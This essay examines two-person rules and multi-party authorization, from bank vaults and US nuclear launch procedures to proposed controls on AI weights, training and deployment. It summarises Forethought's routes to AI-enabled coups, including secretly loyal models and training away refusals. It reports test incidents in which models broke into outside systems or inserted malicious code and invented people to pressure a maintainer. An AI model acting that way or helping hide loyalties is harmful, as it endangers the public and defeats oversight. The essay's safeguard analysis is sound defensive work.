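# Multi-Party Authorization and the Two-Person Rule for Powerful AI Systems

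## What joint authorization is and why it is proposed for AI

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part before an action can go ahead. Banks apply it to vaults, armed forces to nuclear weapons, and security staff to computer commands that could do serious damage. Multi-party authorization is the general case, in which an action needs approval from several parties, who may belong to different organizations. Some researchers want to extend the practice to the most powerful AI systems, so that no executive, general or head of state acting alone could use such a system for private ends.

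A bank vault illustrates the parts of a joint authorization system. In an example from BankersOnline, a compliance site for bankers, the vault takes both a key and a combination; one employee has the key and another knows the combination. Each is a *keyholder*, a person or body whose approval counts toward the required number, called the *threshold*. The threshold here is two out of two, so the bank can't open the vault when either employee is ill. A larger bank might prefer a lock that any three of five officers can open (3-of-5, or k-of-n in general). The *administrator* is the person who can call in the locksmith, cut a new key or remove an officer from the list, and who could therefore get the money without any keyholder's approval.

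Bankers distinguish joint authorization, which concerns a single act, from segregation of duties, where different people handle successive stages of a transaction and nobody runs it from start to finish. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a stricter definition in its glossary entry for *two-person control*. It requires at least two authorized people to watch and control the material at all times, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure, so turning the second key just because a colleague asked would not meet it.

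The two-person rule is meant to stop a lone insider, and it has a long record of failing against people who can reach both keyholders. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, describes the theft of a gold shipment from London to Paris in 1855. The railway used safes with two locks and kept the keys in different towns. An accomplice inside the company supplied a wax impression of one key, and the thief took an impression of the other after finding it in an unlocked cupboard. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, an insider told robbers which two guards each knew part of the vault combination. The robbers poured accelerant over both men, who gave in. A standard US security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, advises organizations to consider rotating the duty so that the same two people have less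 chance to collude. Rotation would not have protected the Heathrow guards from coercion, and a head of state has more ways to coerce people than robbers do.

### Authority, ability and the difference between a rule and a lock

*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes, for nuclear weapons, between authority, the legal right to order an act, and ability, the physical or technical power to carry it out. In several countries, one leader has sole authority to order a strike, while crews much further down the chain of command have the ability to launch it. A two-person rule among the crews divides that ability. This makes it more likely that the weapons will be fired only on the leader's order, but it does not limit the leader's authority. Similarly, giving two bank clerks half the means each of opening a vault protects the owner, who can still order both of them to open it.

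Independently of that distinction, Pedersen separates engineered safeguards, such as a safe that will not open without two combinations, from human ones, which depend on people following a procedure. If an AI company's policy requires two managers to sign before anyone copies its best model, the chief executive who issued the policy can waive it in an email. But if the company has encrypted the model and divided the decryption key between two people, the chief executive has to win over the second person or find engineers willing to rebuild the system, and either course takes time and leaves witnesses.

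In practice the line is blurrier, because every lock depends on how people use and guard it. In the 1855 railway theft, the thieves didn't break the safes' locks. The weakness was the cupboard where the keys were kept. Outside inspection helps with these human practices. For example, NCUA, the US credit union regulator, tells its examiners to verify that two people open and count cash deliveries to the vault.

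### What there is to lock

An AI model consists mostly of its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The largest models have many billions of weights, but they fit in files that a person can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A *training run* is the computation that produces the weights. Software repeatedly feeds the model text or sets it tasks, measures its errors and slightly adjusts the weights, using thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. A shorter run, called fine-tuning, can change how a finished model behaves, including which requests it refuses.

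So a keyholder might have to approve copying the weights, changing them, starting a large run, or giving an order to a model already in use in an office or a weapon. Approval is much easier to enforce for some of these acts than for others.

### The check that AI could remove

The fullest case for worrying about who commands AI is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers, and all of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. This need for labour limits a ruler's power even if no constitution lists it as a check.

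Davidson explained how the check operates in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. He cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh's view that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect other soldiers to go along with it. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have won, which becomes true if nobody contradicts them. In the United States, soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect their comrades to be too, so a president would find it very hard to get the army's help in overturning the law. Even a successful coup may not last. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because too much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country.

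Replacing the people in these jobs with machines removes a ruler's dependence on their cooperation. A robot soldier has no comrades to worry about, and it takes the Constitution into account only if someone designs it to. Davidson thinks it might be entirely legal under current US law to program such robots simply to obey the commander in chief. To preserve the possibility of refusal, someone has to build it into the machines deliberately, and joint authorization is one way to do so. The machines could require approval from a handful of named people, in place of the cooperation of thousands that a ruler once needed.

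That is a poor exchange in some respects. The old check covered every order, including those nobody had thought to list, and relied on people the ruler mostly had not picked. A handful of keyholders are appointed and see only the acts sent to them for approval. But keys are better in one respect. On Singh's account, a soldier who dislikes a coup may still go along because resisting alone is dangerous and useless. A keyholder in a two-of-two arrangement can stop the act alone by declining, whatever anyone else expects.

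### Three routes to a seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could take over a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

The most open of them is to make AI systems loyal to the leader of an institution. In one scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow the head of state. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Leaders have lawful authority and ordinary reasons to want obedience, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do when a court and a president disagree about what the law is.

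Loyalty can also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced human researchers with obedient AI could order it to hide a loyalty in the next generation of models. Each generation would then hide the loyalty in its successor, until an army bought a compromised system. Testers might find nothing, particularly if the company's own systems were far more advanced than theirs. This route requires the most engineering, and Davidson acknowledges that it may not work. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems to control different equipment, contractors would review the designs, and military security staff already look for similar tampering by foreign spies.

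On the remaining route, a few people get exclusive access to an AI's capabilities, and the AI need not be in the army or the government. Executives could demand unmonitored use of the strongest model by citing productivity, and officials could demand it by citing national security. They could then use it to plan a political takeover, break into military systems, or design and manufacture weapons in secret, without the large human workforce that would once have exposed them.

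The routes reinforce one another, since an openly obedient workforce inside a company makes the hidden loyalty easy to insert. A coup also doesn't need most of the army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest stayed out of it. According to Davidson, if 10% of the machines are secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter wins. Requiring joint approval for 90% of a robot army could therefore still leave the remaining 10% able to take control of the capital.

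Asked how likely this is in the United States, Davidson said about 10%, and called the number very made up. He assumed that a couple of the necessary steps were each less likely than not, then wondered whether the estimate should be higher because a company and a government are separate routes to the same outcome. The figure is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger.

### Where joint approval fits among the remedies

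Davidson and his co-authors propose three kinds of remedy: rules about what AI may be used for, technical measures to enforce them, and steps to give more people the information and power to object. Most of these proposals do not involve joint authorization. They want outside auditors to search models for hidden loyalties, companies to disclose what their systems can do, armies to buy from several suppliers, and governments to avoid merging AI development into one project unless other risks require it.

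They still propose joint approval in several places. For armed robots, they offer two designs. In one, each junior officer commands a small group of robots, so a general can move a large force only by going through human subordinates, as now. In the other, large groups of machines act together but take no order until several people have approved it. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto them. Inside companies, they suggest requiring several people's permission to use models without guardrails, meaning versions that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They also want several people to review all the code that goes into developing a model, though they concede that two reviewers could conspire. Contracts could also give a government and a company each a veto over especially dangerous projects, which is multi-party authorization between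 organizations.

A rival idea is to build the refusal into the AI itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried this in the document it calls Claude's constitution. The article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic itself makes the request. Forethought similarly wants AI that follows the law and will not help anyone plant a secret loyalty.

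An AI that refuses unlawful orders could stop one that no keyholder saw. But whoever can fine-tune the model may be able to train the refusal away, so this safeguard also requires controls on changes to the model's weights. The AI also has to interpret unclear laws. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that American independence was illegal, and Davidson agreed that AI systems faithful to today's law might lock in too much. Human keyholders can at least argue such a case when it arises, though they may argue it badly.

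The paper acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It responds that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people who would lose by a change can resist it. It also suggests that many people who would take power if it fell into their hands would probably never set out to get it. If so, even a removable safeguard might prevent most attempts. This last argument is the most useful for joint approval, but it is a guess about human character and barely addresses a leader who has already decided to seize power.

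Against that leader, the number of people who must approve an action matters less than who is subject to the rule and who can remove it. The rule might apply to the engineer who could steal the weights, or to the chief executive and the president who give the engineer orders.

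## What nuclear command shows about whom a lock binds

American missile officers cannot fire their weapons without a second officer, but the president, who gives them the order, needs nobody's agreement. The United States has published more about its launch arrangements than any other nuclear power, so they are the best evidence available on how a two-person rule affects the person in command.

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a restraint on generals. *All the King's Weapons* (2025), Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki was bombed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that a third bomb would soon be ready. The army's chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Until then, Harry Truman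 had largely let the military's plans proceed. In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he said that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. That September, the National Security Council made the president's control formal policy.

Bombs had no locks then, so Truman relied on custody. According to *The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016), the military kept the non-nuclear parts and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the nuclear cores. An officer who wanted a working bomb therefore needed the civilians' cooperation. The president appointed all five commissioners and could direct them to hand weapons over, so the division did not restrain him. By the end of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, about 90% of the weapons were in military hands, and some commanders had advance authority to use them.

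### From the president to the launch crews

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, called the "football", which contains a menu of prepared strikes and the equipment to order one. Advisers may join an emergency conference, but the president doesn't have to consult them. According to Knight-Boyle, the order stands even if everyone in the room objects.

The president then contacts a command centre, usually the one in the Pentagon, and has to prove their identity. A duty officer reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from a plastic card called the "biscuit" (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, *Right of Launch*, 2020). The officer checks the president's identity but has no vote on the strike, so this is not joint authorization, even though two people take part.

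Next, the command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes to show that the order is genuine and codes to unlock the missiles. This can take as little as a minute.

Only the launch crews work under a full two-person rule. Five two-officer crews control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Each crew opens a safe, compares the codes inside with those in the message, enters the war plan number and unlocks the missiles with the code it has just received. At the set time, both officers turn their keys together. The keyholes are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both, according to AMU Edge, a site run by American Military University, which cites the Air Force's museum for the distance.

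Even then, the crew has cast only one vote, and the missiles will not launch until another launch centre or an airborne command post concurs. Two officers who conspired to launch, or were coerced into it, could not do so from their own bunker. The Heathrow robbers succeeded because both guards were in the same building, and requiring a second launch centre removes that weakness. Submarines instead divide the task within one crew. Knight-Boyle lists four officers, including the captain, who must take part in a launch.

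The voting system also makes refusal difficult. Two votes out of five are enough, so the missiles would still launch if three whole crews refused. To stop a launch, at least one officer in each of four bunkers would have to refuse within about two minutes, and the airborne post would have to hold back too. An organization chooses a low threshold among many keyholders when it worries about a rogue crew but worries more about weapons failing to fire.

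The crews also don't know enough to judge an order. Nobody tells an officer underground why the order came or whether enemy missiles are coming, and the military presumes that an order from above is lawful. An officer who disobeys a lawful order can be sentenced to five years' confinement in peacetime and to death in wartime. In 1973 Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and he lost his job.

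That leaves a few senior officers who might object. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would want to know the reason for an order that came out of the blue, and that officers must refuse an illegal one. He thought it possible in theory but implausible that they would simply comply. Wellerstein thinks it is wishful to count on officers to object, because their drills teach them to carry out orders at once. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, also told Knight-Boyle that he worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war than about one who snaps in peacetime. It is also easier to argue in wartime that a strike is lawful.

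Officials have occasionally tried to require a second person's consent informally. Knight-Boyle recounts that in 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to clear any nuclear order from Richard Nixon with him or Henry Kissinger, though Wellerstein doubts this story. Around the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if a nuclear order came. Officers had no duty to obey Schlesinger's or Milley's instructions, and the president could have bypassed both men.

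The two-person rule in the bunkers protects the president's sole authority, and the rest of the system gets the president's order carried out quickly.

### What a permissive action link does

The locks inside nuclear weapons came from a worry about allies. Around 1960, a group from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected American weapons stationed with NATO forces. At a German airfield, they found an aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs and ready to fly, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

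In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered permissive action links (PALs) for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Mic's article *The Nuclear Launch Code Used to Be "00000000"* wrongly describes the directive as covering every American nuclear weapon at home and abroad.

Commanders resisted locks on nuclear weapons because a jammed lock or a late code could prevent a lawful strike. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, adds that some feared an enemy would be less deterred by weapons that might not fire. Commanders came to accept the locks partly because they gave them more freedom in a crisis to scatter weapons, so that a surprise attack was less likely to destroy them, and still control their use.

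Installing PALs took years. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. When two NATO members fought each other in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still lacked the locks. The military took another two years to finish installing them.

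*Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Department of Defense safety manual, describes a permissive action link (PAL) as a coded device in the warhead. Without the right input, the circuits that prepare the warhead for arming will not work. The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks. Electromechanical switches with four-digit codes followed, then versions with six digits and later twelve. Newer PALs also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Some accept several different codes, so that headquarters can unlock one group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked.

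Bombers and land-based missiles also have coded systems separate from the PAL. The president carries a card that proves identity but does not carry the codes for any of these locks. The National Security Agency issues the launch codes, and crews receive the ones they need with the order. Blair and colleagues explain that for a limited strike, the message contains a code that works only for the chosen missiles.

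A PAL accepts the right code from anybody, so it does not by itself require several people to act together, despite its reputation for doing so. The reputation has some basis, since designers made an early four-digit lock so that two people could each know half the combination, and Lewis and Tertrais count split codes among the forms that a two-person rule can take. But in such cases the requirement for two people comes from how the organization hands out the digits. If it gives the whole code to one officer, it has a PAL but no two-person rule. The same would be true of a PAL-style lock on an AI training run.

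### The code of eight zeros

A code is useful only if the people it is meant to stop don't have it. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, said that in his time the code was eight zeros. His 2004 column about this is preserved in a blog post, *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013). Blair wrote that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was astonished to learn from him that the military had installed the locks but everyone knew the combination. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about anything that might delay a wartime order, and crews had to confirm as part of their checklist that the panel showed only zeros.

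The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that nobody had ever used that code to enable a Minuteman missile.

In response, Blair (2015) cited a 1973 technical manual in which the code switches are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions" and the launch checklist has no step for entering a different code. The 1978 manual includes that step. According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the change was made because the command wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift, which meant relaxing the rule that both keep watch. To compensate, it removed the enabling code from the launch centres and arranged for it to arrive with the launch order. Blair complains that the Air Force's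 reply to Congress omitted this change and gave the impression that crews had always needed a code from outside.

Whether the code was all zeros remains in some doubt. Switches that rest at zero in normal conditions might have been moved in a real launch, and on that point Blair relies on his own memory and the missing step in the checklist. It matters more that the crews had the enabling code in the room with them until 1977, as the command's history shows, so the lock did not restrain them whatever the digits were. This doesn't mean one person could have started a war, because a launch still took two keys and a second launch centre.

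The episode is discouraging evidence about compliance. Strategic Air Command administered the lock, so it could satisfy its civilian superiors by installing the equipment and still defeat their purpose by choosing where to keep the code. A defence secretary might learn of this only decades later. Blair says that crews had also been breaking the two-person rule for years by sleeping on duty. The command finally introduced a code that the crews did not already have because it was trying to save money by employing fewer crews.

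### Two governments, two keys

Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 Thor missiles from bases in England. The United States supplied the missiles and their warheads. A British officer's key began the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. As in a Minuteman bunker, the procedure required two officers with two keys, but the Thor officers answered to different governments, so neither the president nor the prime minister could order both of them to turn their keys.

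British leaders had less success in getting a written veto. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use atomic weapons against a third without the other's consent. Knight-Boyle writes that the US Atomic Energy Act ended that arrangement in 1946, and that Truman refused to give Clement Attlee a written promise of consultation in 1950, when American bombers and bomb components were arriving in Britain. Eisenhower did accept the Murphy-Dean agreement of 1958, which set out how the two governments would reach a joint decision, but it made consultation depend on the circumstances at the time. A president in a hurry could therefore act without British consent and claim to have kept the agreement, though he could not launch a Thor missile without British participation.

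NATO later achieved a similar effect through custody. Under the 1996 procedures in the Department of Defense's manual, an American unit guards the weapons that an allied force would deliver. The unit hands them over only after receiving valid orders both from NATO's commanders and through the American chain of command.

These arrangements restrained heads of government, but only over the weapons they covered. The United States had thousands of others, and Britain had its own bombers. Lewis and Tertrais describe a similar limit within the alliance, where collective nuclear use requires a consensus of the members but the United States, Britain and France can each use their own weapons alone.

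Less is known about Russia. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a communications briefcase, called a *cheget*. Wellerstein reported in 2019 that a launch probably takes two "votes" out of the three, but he could not establish whether the president's must be one of them. If it need not be, the other two could in principle launch without him. Lewis and Tertrais group Russia with the United States and France as countries that treat the decision as the president's own. Russia's president appoints the other two men, so needing a second vote may restrain him very little. Russia also has a system called Perimetr, meant to make retaliation possible after an attack on the leadership. Lewis and Tertrais note that somebody has to switch it on and that a person remains involved in the decision.

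A second consent can also disappear when one person holds both jobs. According to Wellerstein, China requires approval from the heads of two committees, but the same leader headed both. Israel seems to have planned for this. Its prime minister and defence minister must reportedly both agree, and when one politician holds both posts, as has often happened, another minister takes over the second role.

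### Whether the president should need a second consent

War with Iran has revived the American argument. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president showed many psychological traits that could lead to an indefensible use of nuclear weapons. By November, more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

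Wellerstein uses the military's own practice to argue that a president's order to use nuclear weapons should require a second person's consent. A two-person rule is standard everywhere else in the handling of nuclear weapons because any individual may err or go wrong, and he applies the same reasoning to presidents. He asks those who trust the generals to refuse a mad order why that veto isn't made formal. An informal veto is unpredictable, and it gives soldiers the final decision, which Truman set out to prevent.

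The usual objections to requiring a second person to approve a nuclear launch concern speed, deterrence and the constitution. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide, and the second person could be asleep, out of contact or dead. An enemy might try to disable the system by killing one of the two people. Knight-Boyle adds that if the two people disagreed, the country might be unable to respond to an attack.

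Speed matters much less when the president wants to strike first. Knight-Boyle herself observes that the time pressure disappears without an incoming attack, and most of the proposals apply only to first use. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require Congress to approve a first strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, would have the defence secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except under enemy attack. Knight-Boyle replies that officials could waste time arguing over whether an attack had begun. This is a real difficulty in borderline cases, but such a dispute is unlikely when there is no sign of an attack.

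A fallback rule could cover cases where a keyholder can't be reached. Wellerstein describes a plan by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists, under which a strike would also need the agreement of the first and second in line to replace the president, usually the vice president and the speaker of the House. If neither could be reached in a reasonable time, authority would return to the president alone, so an enemy would gain nothing by killing them. On deterrence more generally, Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries see countries that decide collectively as less credible.

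Choosing the second person is harder. The defence secretary is the usual suggestion, but Knight-Boyle points out that a president is unlikely to appoint one who would stand in the way. The speaker of the House is more independent, since the House chooses the speaker and the president cannot dismiss one. Congress as a whole is more independent still, but Wellerstein suspects that requiring its consent would amount to a ban on first strikes, because it would never approve one. He also cites research showing that members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president, so independence doesn't guarantee good judgement.

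Knight-Boyle and Wellerstein disagree about whether the constitution allows a veto over the commander in chief. Knight-Boyle doubts that one would survive a legal challenge, and thinks it undemocratic to give a veto to an unelected official. Wellerstein answers that the constitution divides military power between the president and Congress, and that no statute specifies who may order a nuclear strike. Lewis and Tertrais avoid the problem by proposing consultation without a veto. They would have Congress require the president, if time allows, to hear from the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. This might slow an impulsive president, but a determined one could still go ahead because none of the three could block the order.

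Another approach is to remove the need for haste. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wanted to restrain presidents from striking first without cause and protect them from being rushed into retaliation. Wellerstein summarizes his plan as phasing out land-based missiles and other weapons that a president might feel obliged to use before losing them. The remaining forces could survive an attack and retaliate later, leaving time for a second opinion even in a war.

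Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the danger. That seems too pessimistic about first use, where her objections are weakest. She is more persuasive on who would impose a second-consent rule. A president could create one by directive, but she thinks none is likely to limit the office this way, and the next president could cancel it. Under such a directive, the president would administer the lock meant to bind the president.

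Wellerstein suggested in 2016 that anyone who wanted a real check should build it into the technology, so that an order would need to come through more than one source of authority. Removing the check would then take engineering work as well as a signature, although the engineers would still work for the president.

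## Deciding which acts need joint approval, and how many approvals

Every extra approval takes someone's time and makes a justified act more likely to stall. An AI company or an army therefore has to choose which acts need joint approval and how many keyholders must agree to each.

### Choosing the acts

Whether an act needs joint approval depends most on whether it can be reversed. Joint approval happens beforehand, so it is wasted on mistakes that are easy to fix later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI programs that write and operate software, contrasts restarting a service with replacing the credentials that programs use to identify themselves. A restart is usually harmless because another restart will fix it, but replacing credentials can lock the operators out of their own recovery tools. The guide recommends widening an AI's authority one class of action at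 a time, since hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that it can replace credentials safely. It adds that rare, serious failures may never appear in the record. Likewise, a few years without incident are a poor reason to stop requiring joint approval for people.

An act is also reversible only if somebody notices that it went wrong. A company can go back to an earlier version of a model, but it won't if it doesn't know the new version has a hidden loyalty.

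*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them by reflex. It proposes sorting an AI's actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest. A company could sort its staff's requests in the same way. But anyone who can edit the list of acts permitted without joint approval could bypass the requirement by adding every act to the list, so changes to it need joint approval too.

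The other three tests are how much harm a delay would do, how easily someone could get the same result without the keyholders, and which of Forethought's three routes to a seizure of power the lock would obstruct: open loyalty to a leader, secret loyalty, or exclusive access. The table applies all five tests to six acts. A model's *standing instructions* are the text its operator places ahead of every user's request, for example to settle whose orders take priority.

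| Act | Can anyone undo it? | How often? | Cost of delay | Ways around the lock | Route it obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Mostly, by stopping the run or deleting the result | Rarely | Idle chips, and rivals keep working | Split the run into smaller ones, or build on an existing model | Secret loyalty, exclusive access |
| Copying or decrypting weights | Not once a copy is outside | Copying out: rarely. Decrypting: constantly | Copying out: low. Decrypting: high | Steal the weights from a machine that is running them | Exclusive access |
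| Retraining a model or changing its standing instructions | Yes, if someone notices in time | Constantly in research, less often for models in use | High in research, usually low for models in use | Retrain a private copy, or tamper with the data beforehand | Open and secret loyalty |
| Lifting limits for internal users | Access yes, but not what the user did with it | Regularly, for safety tests | Moderate | Train the limits out of a copy | Exclusive access |
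| Switching off monitoring | The gap in the record is permanent | Rarely | Low, unless the monitor itself is faulty | Use a machine that nobody monitors | All three, since each needs concealment at some stage |
| Military deployment | Machines can be recalled while they obey; deaths are final | Fielding: rarely. Orders: often | Fielding: low. Orders under attack: very high | Keep some machines outside the rule | Open and secret loyalty |

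Copying weights out of a company's secure systems is the clearest case for joint approval, because it is irreversible, rare and seldom urgent. Joint approval is harder to require for decryption, since servers may have to decrypt the weights every time they load the model. Keyholders could instead approve a standing permission for named machines that expires after a set time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI companies use their own unreleased models, suggests expiring authorizations, among other controls, and borrowing from the dual control of nuclear weapons.

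Retraining is harder to classify. Forethought concedes that technical staff fine-tune models all the time for research, and that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules. If two people had to approve each experiment, the approvals would soon become a formality. Stix and colleagues propose a narrower rule, that no employee should be able to carry out a large fine-tuning run unmonitored. A workable rule would be to record experiments but require joint approval for changes to any model that customers, governments or the company's own automated researchers rely on.

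Large training runs are rare enough to require joint approval, and developers can bear the delay. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. But OpenAI chose that pause, and might be much less patient with one imposed by others. The bigger weakness of requiring joint approval for training runs is that there are many ways to get around it.

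Limits and monitoring should be used together, as an accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. In July 2026 its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. They had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the exercise. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the AI acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. General security monitoring eventually detected suspicious traffic, and staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

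A second signature would probably not have prevented this, because open internet access was common practice in such tests. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access, which used to be the default. For joint approval to help in such cases, keyholders need to see lifted limits, an open network and absent monitoring in combination, because they are much more dangerous together than separately. Approval should also lapse when a stronger model arrives.

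Military systems need separate approval rules for fielding a robot force and for giving it orders afterwards. Fielding is slow and rare, so several people can approve it without much loss, but combat orders may be too urgent for that. This favours a sliding scale like the one Forethought suggests, in which larger changes of objective could need approval from more people.

A company that could require joint approval for only three acts should probably choose copying model weights out of its systems, changing models already in use, and switching off monitoring. Monitoring needs protection because it records the traces people usually leave when they bypass the other controls. It might be better to ban a few acts than to allow them with joint approval. Forethought raises the possibility of never training a general model without guardrails, and making a special version only when a particular test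 needs one.

### Counting the approvals

A lock can fail by letting a wrongful act through or by blocking a rightful one. Suppose each keyholder has probability c of being corrupt, meaning that he or she would approve a wrongful act because of a bribe, a threat or loyalty to the plotter. A k-of-n lock lets the act through if at least k of the n keyholders are corrupt:

P(wrongful approval) = Σ C(n, j) cʲ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

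C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. Now suppose each keyholder also has probability u of being unavailable. The lock blocks a rightful act if fewer than k people remain, which happens when at least n − k + 1 are missing:

P(blocking) = Σ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − k + 1 to n

Both formulas assume that the keyholders are independent, so that one person's corruption or absence makes another's no more likely.

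Suppose c = 0.1 and u = 0.05, figures invented for illustration. Under 2-of-2, both people must be corrupt, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Under 2-of-3, any two corrupt people are enough. The probability that a particular pair is corrupt and the third person is honest is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The three possible pairs give 0.027, and the probability that all three people are corrupt adds 0.001, for a total of 0.028. The last column of the next table is explained below.

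| Threshold | Wrongful approval | Blocking a rightful act | Wrongful approval with a 5% chance that one person controls everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01 | 0.0975 | 0.060 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.0073 | 0.077 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 0.0012 | 0.058 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0005 | 0.023 | 0.050 |

Requiring approval from both of two keyholders is fairly safe against corruption, but it fails almost one time in ten because someone is ill or travelling. Adding a third keyholder while still requiring two approvals nearly eliminates those failures but almost triples the chance of wrongful approval. Requiring three approvals from five keyholders is better than two-of-two on both counts, provided the organization can find five people as trustworthy as the original two.

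Adding keyholders without raising the threshold makes wrongful approval more likely. If an administrator adds two keyholders to a 3-of-5 list and still requires three approvals, the probability of wrongful approval rises from 0.0086 to about 0.026. A leader who can't persuade the existing keyholders might therefore propose lengthening the list, which would seem reasonable.

The blocking figures are also optimistic, because they assume that keyholders fail to approve rightful requests only when absent. A corrupt keyholder might refuse such requests to sabotage a rival or extract a favour. If every corrupt keyholder did so, each keyholder would have a 0.15 probability of failing to approve, and 3-of-5 would block about 0.027 of rightful acts, more than 20 times the figure in the table.

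Repeated requests raise the chance of a wrongful approval. Suppose each honest keyholder has a one in ten chance of being fooled by any wrongful request. A 3-of-5 group then approves fewer than one in a hundred such requests. But someone who submitted a hundred, each judged afresh, would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one through. Keyholders should therefore be able to see what their colleagues have already refused.

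### When the keyholders fail together

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose there is a probability s that one person controls every keyholder, perhaps because that person can dismiss them all. The chance of wrongful approval becomes

s + (1 − s) × W

where W is the figure from the first formula. With s = 0.05, wrongful approval under 3-of-5 rises from 0.0086 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 0.058. That is nearly seven times as high, and barely better than 2-of-2.

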